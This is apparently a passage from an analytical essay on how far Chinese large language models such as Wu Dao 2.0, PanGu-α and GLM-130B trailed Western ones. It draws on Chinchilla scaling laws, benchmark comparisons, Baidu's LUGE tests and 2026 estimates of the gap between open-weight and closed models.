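The main translation in ChinAI #144, which came out soon after the launch, was a Chinese humour blogger's collection of AI failures. In the comments, a reader asked whether Ding planned to write about Wu Dao 2.0, which seemed "like a big deal" but had received "pretty shallow" coverage in English. Ding's own essay in that issue questioned the common belief that the Chinese public is unusually optimistic about AI, because the survey behind it had left out Xinjiang and Tibet and an unusually large share of Chinese respondents had answered "don't know". He was sceptical of sweeping comparisons between China and the United States at the time, but the essay did not assess Wu Dao.

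In a later interview for Asterisk's *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, Ding was asked for the most annoying misconception about Chinese AI and named the overestimation of China's capabilities. "This happens every time a new Chinese model is released," he said, and gave Wu Dao 2.0 as his example.

### The reply that scale was an achievement in itself

One can accept all these doubts and still think the models were impressive, because training at this scale was very hard. Towards Data Science, rather than Ding himself, called Huawei's model "a feat" that required "deep engineering and technical know-how" in the notes to its June 2021 podcast episode with him as the guest, *China's AI ambitions and why they matter*.

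The technical report supports this view with evidence beyond the Ascend chips. Preparing the data was also a large engineering job. Web pages often repeat one another, so the team wanted to remove near-duplicates. The standard software took more than eight hours to process less than 200 megabytes. At that rate, 500 gigabytes would have taken over two years. The team wrote a version that spread the work over many machines and processed 500 gigabytes in three and a half hours.

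The short training run is also less embarrassing if the main purpose was to test the system. By the time the team stopped, it had trained a 207-billion-parameter model for 260,000 steps on new chips and new software. Training on another 260 billion tokens would have improved the model but taught the team less about whether the chips and software worked. Zeng and colleagues also released the software that divides a model among chips, so other developers could benefit even if they had no use for PanGu-α.

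For Wu Dao, the best evidence of this kind is BAAI's FastMoE software. Tsinghua University says that it ran 47 times faster than "a naive PyTorch implementation", meaning one without special optimization. That is a weak baseline, and a comparison with Google's software would have been more informative. Still, FastMoE was useful to laboratories that could not use Google's chips, regardless of how well the 1.75-trillion-parameter model performed.

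## Where the two readings part

Ding and Xiao gave both readings within about two months. In April 2023 they judged that top Chinese models were "not far behind the state of the art" in the West. In June, writing in Foreign Affairs with the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, they put China "years, not months" behind in large language models. Neither judgment comes from ChinAI.

For the April survey, Ding and Xiao chose 26 models from 2020 to 2022, partly for their parameter counts and training compute. They read the papers and Chinese discussion of them, and interviewed researchers at leading labs, some of whom had worked on the models. They then judged performance by size and by results on Western benchmarks.

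### When size is a fair guide

The argument from size relies on scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably as they grow. Ding and Xiao write that Chinese developers released models larger than GPT-3 within a year of its announcement, citing PanGu-α and Inspur's Yuan 1.0. But their table lists Yuan 1.0's release as October 2021, seventeen months after GPT-3. Of the two, only PanGu-α came out within a year, and its developers had stopped training it early.

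In the same passage they cite DeepMind's Chinchilla as showing that more training data may matter as much as a larger model. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, had asked how a developer with a fixed amount of compute should divide it between parameters and text. Earlier research had favoured parameters: with ten times the compute, make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and found that the two should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. One of their three methods was to fit this formula to the results:

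$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$L$ is the model's prediction error, $N$ its parameter count and $D$ the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants estimated from the training runs. $E$ is the error that would remain even for a perfect model, because nobody can fully predict text. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the training text grows. Adding parameters doesn't reduce the third term, so a model trained on little text will have a high error even if it is large.

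Chinchilla tested this prediction. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for the much larger Gopher and 43.9% for GPT-3.

The formula also explains why size had looked like such a good guide. GPT-3, Gopher and several other large models were all trained on about 300 billion tokens. If $D$ is the same for every model, the third term is too, and the larger model should have the lower error. Ding and Xiao's two statements are therefore compatible as long as the models were trained on similar amounts of text. PanGu-α doesn't meet that condition, but Yuan 1.0 roughly does, since its reported compute implies about 240 billion tokens, or 180 billion if the compute figure includes recomputation.

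Hoffmann and colleagues also estimated how many tokens a model of each size needs to make the best use of its compute. The token targets below for PanGu-α and GLM-130B are interpolated between their estimates for the sizes they list.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens used | Tokens needed | Used as share of needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.7 trillion | 8% |
| PanGu-α | 207 billion | 40 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.9% |
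| ERNIE 3.0 | 10 billion | 375 billion | 205 billion | 183% |
| GLM-130B | 130 billion | 400 billion | 2.8 trillion | 14% |

GPT-3 was badly undertrained too, so PanGu-α's developers were following normal practice when they made a model too large for its data. They just went much further. At roughly 20 tokens per parameter, the best model for a given amount of compute $C$ satisfies $C \approx 6N \times 20N = 120N^2$. For PanGu-α's compute, that gives

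$$N \approx \sqrt{\frac{5.0 \times 10^{22}}{120}} \approx 2.0 \times 10^{10}$$

or a 20-billion-parameter model trained on about 400 billion tokens. It would have been a tenth of the size, and probably better.

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is only a rule of thumb. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, notes that other researchers have confirmed that model size and training data should grow at roughly the same rate, but that fewer tokens per parameter may be best when the text is of higher quality. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), developers now deliberately train some small models on far more tokens than the ratio suggests, because small models are cheaper to run. Neither point justifies PanGu-α's ratio of tokens to parameters.

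GLM-130B, from Tsinghua and the company Zhipu, is a useful test because its developers had read the Chinchilla paper. Tsinghua KEG had 96 Nvidia servers for 60 days in 2022 and, citing that paper, tried to train the model on as many tokens as possible. The model had half as many parameters as ERNIE 3.0 Titan but beat it on all 12 Chinese datasets compared, without fine-tuning or examples. More text may not be the only reason, since the developers trained GLM-130B to fill in blanks and its widest margins came on two reading tests that suited this training.

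In English, GLM-130B scored 44.8% on MMLU, just above GPT-3. Its training compute, estimated with the usual formula, was $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, almost exactly GPT-3's. The two models therefore got nearly equal scores with nearly equal compute, despite very different parameter counts. This is only one pair of models, but it fits the view that compute is a better rough guide to performance than parameter count.

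### How far is "not far"?

Part of the disagreement between the April and June verdicts is about whether to measure how long Chinese labs took to match GPT-3 or how far ahead the best Western models were by then. In a June 2023 interview with Asterisk, Ding said that matching GPT-3 took "about one and a half to two years". GLM-130B took slightly longer, coming out 27 months after GPT-3. By then the best Western models were well ahead. Hoffmann and colleagues had published Chinchilla's results five months earlier, and its MMLU score was 23 points higher than GLM-130B's.

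Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) came closer to answering the second question in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*. Chinese researchers had told them that the country's language models were at least two or three years behind. They also had newer evidence than the April survey, which covered no models released after 2022. Baidu had launched Ernie Bot, its competitor to ChatGPT, with prerecorded examples, and early users found that it struggled with simple mathematics and translation.

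The essay is clearer than the survey about size. It states that more parameters do not make one system better than another, especially without more data and compute to match, and that PanGu-α had much less compute than best practice would recommend. This is a better reading of Chinchilla than the survey's description of size as a "rough proxy" two months earlier.

On Wu Dao 2.0, though, the essay claims more than its evidence supports. In the survey, Ding and Xiao had said that *possible* differences in prompts made some comparisons with GPT-3 unreliable. In the essay, Toner, Xiao and Ding state, without new evidence, that the way researchers posed questions made the model look stronger than it was. They also write that Wu Dao 2.0 combined the predictions of a series of models, which inflated its parameter count. TMTPost (钛媒体), in *中国大模型简史01*, the first part of a Chinese history of large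 models published in September 2026, gives 1.75 trillion as the size of the largest single model in the family. The point is hard to settle without a technical paper from BAAI. The essay was meant to persuade Americans that fear of China should not stop them regulating AI, an argument that was easier to make if China was weak.

### Tests in two languages

Ding and Xiao's other evidence for "not far behind" was test results, though they acknowledge that language differences often make Chinese and Western models hard to compare. To get around this, developers could train an English version, as Baidu did for SuperGLUE, or use translation. Baidu used its own translation service to compare its image generator ERNIE-ViLG with OpenAI's DALL-E, and the CogView team translated captions for the same purpose. However, translation errors can look like the model's own.

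About half of GLM-130B's training text was English, so it avoided the problem on English tests and could be tested on MMLU without translation. On the Chinese tests, Tsinghua KEG compared it with Titan rather than GPT-3, so those results don't show how an American model would have done in Chinese, which a Chinese customer would have wanted to know.

Answering that would take good Chinese-language tests, which Baidu was trying to build. ChinAI's *Language Understanding and Generation Evaluation (LUGE) by Baidu*, issue #173, covered the project in early 2022. Baidu had launched it in 2020 with two Chinese professional societies and then worked with 14 other organisations, including Tsinghua and the delivery company Meituan. Downloads rose by 134% between the first and third quarters of 2021. The project had 36 of the promised 100 datasets, which put it behind its three-year schedule, though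 not hopelessly. A steady pace would have produced about 40 to 70 by then, depending on when in 2020 the three years began.

Universities and research institutes made 57% of the submissions to LUGE's evaluations, and industry made 21%. Although these figures don't measure the quality of the entries, they suggest that ranking high on LUGE often meant beating academic groups, while many of the largest models were built by companies. A record on LUGE would therefore be weak evidence of how close Chinese models were to OpenAI's.

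In his own comments in the issue, Ding asked whether LUGE could serve Baidu's interest at the expense of other Chinese researchers. Baidu was both organising the tests and building models that might be evaluated on them. A company in that position could favour tasks its own models did well on, even without meaning to. The outside partners were some protection against this, and Ding did not accuse Baidu of wrongdoing.

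LUGE's organisers planned to add trustworthiness as a goal, meaning that a model should be robust, interpretable and factually consistent. Ding also wondered whether this would extend to ethics and governance, which many observers thought Chinese language researchers neglected. The 2023 survey found some discussion of these subjects in 12 of its 26 projects, though discussing a risk is much easier than testing for it. Factual consistency also matters for comparing ability. A multiple-choice test would not show whether PanGu-α, when summarising a news article, adds claims that are not in it.

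Some Chinese researchers had similar doubts about rankings. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translates remarks from a January 2026 summit in Beijing, where Tencent's Yao Shunyu said that China put a lot of weight on leaderboards. He praised DeepSeek for caring more about what felt good or bad in real use.

### Following and leading

The speed with which Chinese teams followed GPT-3 is good evidence of engineering skill, but weaker evidence of an ability to lead. Ding told Asterisk that OpenAI and DeepMind had more freedom to experiment, while the best Chinese company labs had to meet commercial targets and could justify the cost of something like GPT-3 only after someone else had shown that it worked. He gave the example of InstructGPT, OpenAI's method of using human feedback to improve a model's answers, which he thought mattered more to ChatGPT than scale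 did. He had seen nothing like it in the 26 Chinese models.

TMTPost's history supports this account for Wu Dao. Liu Zhiyuan, a Tsinghua researcher, recalled that before GPT-3 his team worked on a single machine with two or three graphics processors and felt fairly close to the international frontier. After GPT-3 changed his mind, he took a report to BAAI's director to ask for more computing power and got approval within days.

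Baidu, by contrast, released the first ERNIE in 2019, before GPT-3, and its interest in building knowledge into language models grew out of its search engine. GPT-3 may have encouraged Baidu to build a model as large as Titan, but Baidu did not copy the basic idea from it.

Huawei's later experience is the clearest case of an early start that did not last. Digitimes' *Huawei's PanguLM comeback hinges on Richard Yu after credibility hit* (2026) reports that Yu, a senior Huawei executive, admitted in June 2026 that the company's Pangu models had not performed well enough, which he thought unacceptable given their head start. Critics had accused Huawei of copying open-source models, which it denied, and it reorganised the team in 2025. Yu's admission is hard to dismiss as outside prejudice, though he had taken over the business only in autumn 2025 and had some reason to judge the earlier work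 harshly.

The people behind Wu Dao did better. Tang Jie, who led the project, is the founder and chief scientist of Zhipu, a 2019 spin-off from Tsinghua that has become one of China's leading AI companies. The first Wu Dao release included an early GLM model, and Zhipu still uses the GLM name for its main models. Lin Junyang was lead author on the paper about M6, another part of Wu Dao 2.0, and by January 2026 was technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models.

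The connection to Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, is looser. In the transcript from Wallstreetcn's *China's "Four AI Giants" Rarely Share the Stage* (2026), Tang recalls working on code models in 2021 with "Junyang, Kimi, and others". Moonshot's Kimi did not exist yet, so he presumably meant people who later worked on it. His remark is evidence of a shared circle of researchers, but it does not show that Kimi descends from PanGu-α or Wu Dao.

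At the same summit, the moderator asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Lin said 20%, and called even that "very optimistic". Wallstreetcn presented 20% at most as the general view, but in ChinaTalk's translation only Lin gives a number. Yao said the probability was "quite high". Earlier that day, Tang had warned that the gap with the United States "might still be widening", because the best American models were mostly closed and Chinese successes with open models could give a false impression.

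Their reasons were close to Ding's in 2023. Yao said that once someone had shown that a method worked, Chinese teams could usually reproduce it within months, but too few people would risk working on an unproven one. Lin added that American labs might have ten to a hundred times as much compute and spent a huge amount of it on next-generation research, while delivering products used up most of Alibaba's compute.

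Even so, Chinese labs have been following much more closely than Toner, Xiao and Ding described. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with the best closed models available to the public. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days before that date. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows daily until a better open model appears. Raschka notes that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the true gap could be larger.

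Other estimates vary with the tests, but all are well short of two or three years. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap between open and closed models since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. These estimates all compare open models with closed ones rather than China with the United States, and the best American open model was further behind than Kimi.

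Commentators disagree about whether this is still only following. Some critics credit the progress of Chinese models to distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's outputs, which would not by itself put a lab in front. The Chinese commentator 佘宗明 (She Zongming, 2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, replies that Moonshot improved Kimi after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation, and that Moonshot credits the previous model's gains to its own architecture. This is a fair objection to the claim that Chinese labs depend entirely on distillation, but distillation may still have contributed, since Moonshot could have used outputs collected earlier.

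The later record cannot settle how good the models of 2021 were, because Huawei's troubles came after years of changes to its models and team, and Zhipu's success came with new methods and much more computing power. The Wu Dao project may have trained people who later built excellent models, even if Wu Dao was not an excellent model itself. Its makers' statements from the time are more useful. TMTPost later reported that Tang introduced Wu Dao 2.0 on 1 June 2021, Children's Day in China, by calling it a "child" whose intelligence did not yet meet expectations.
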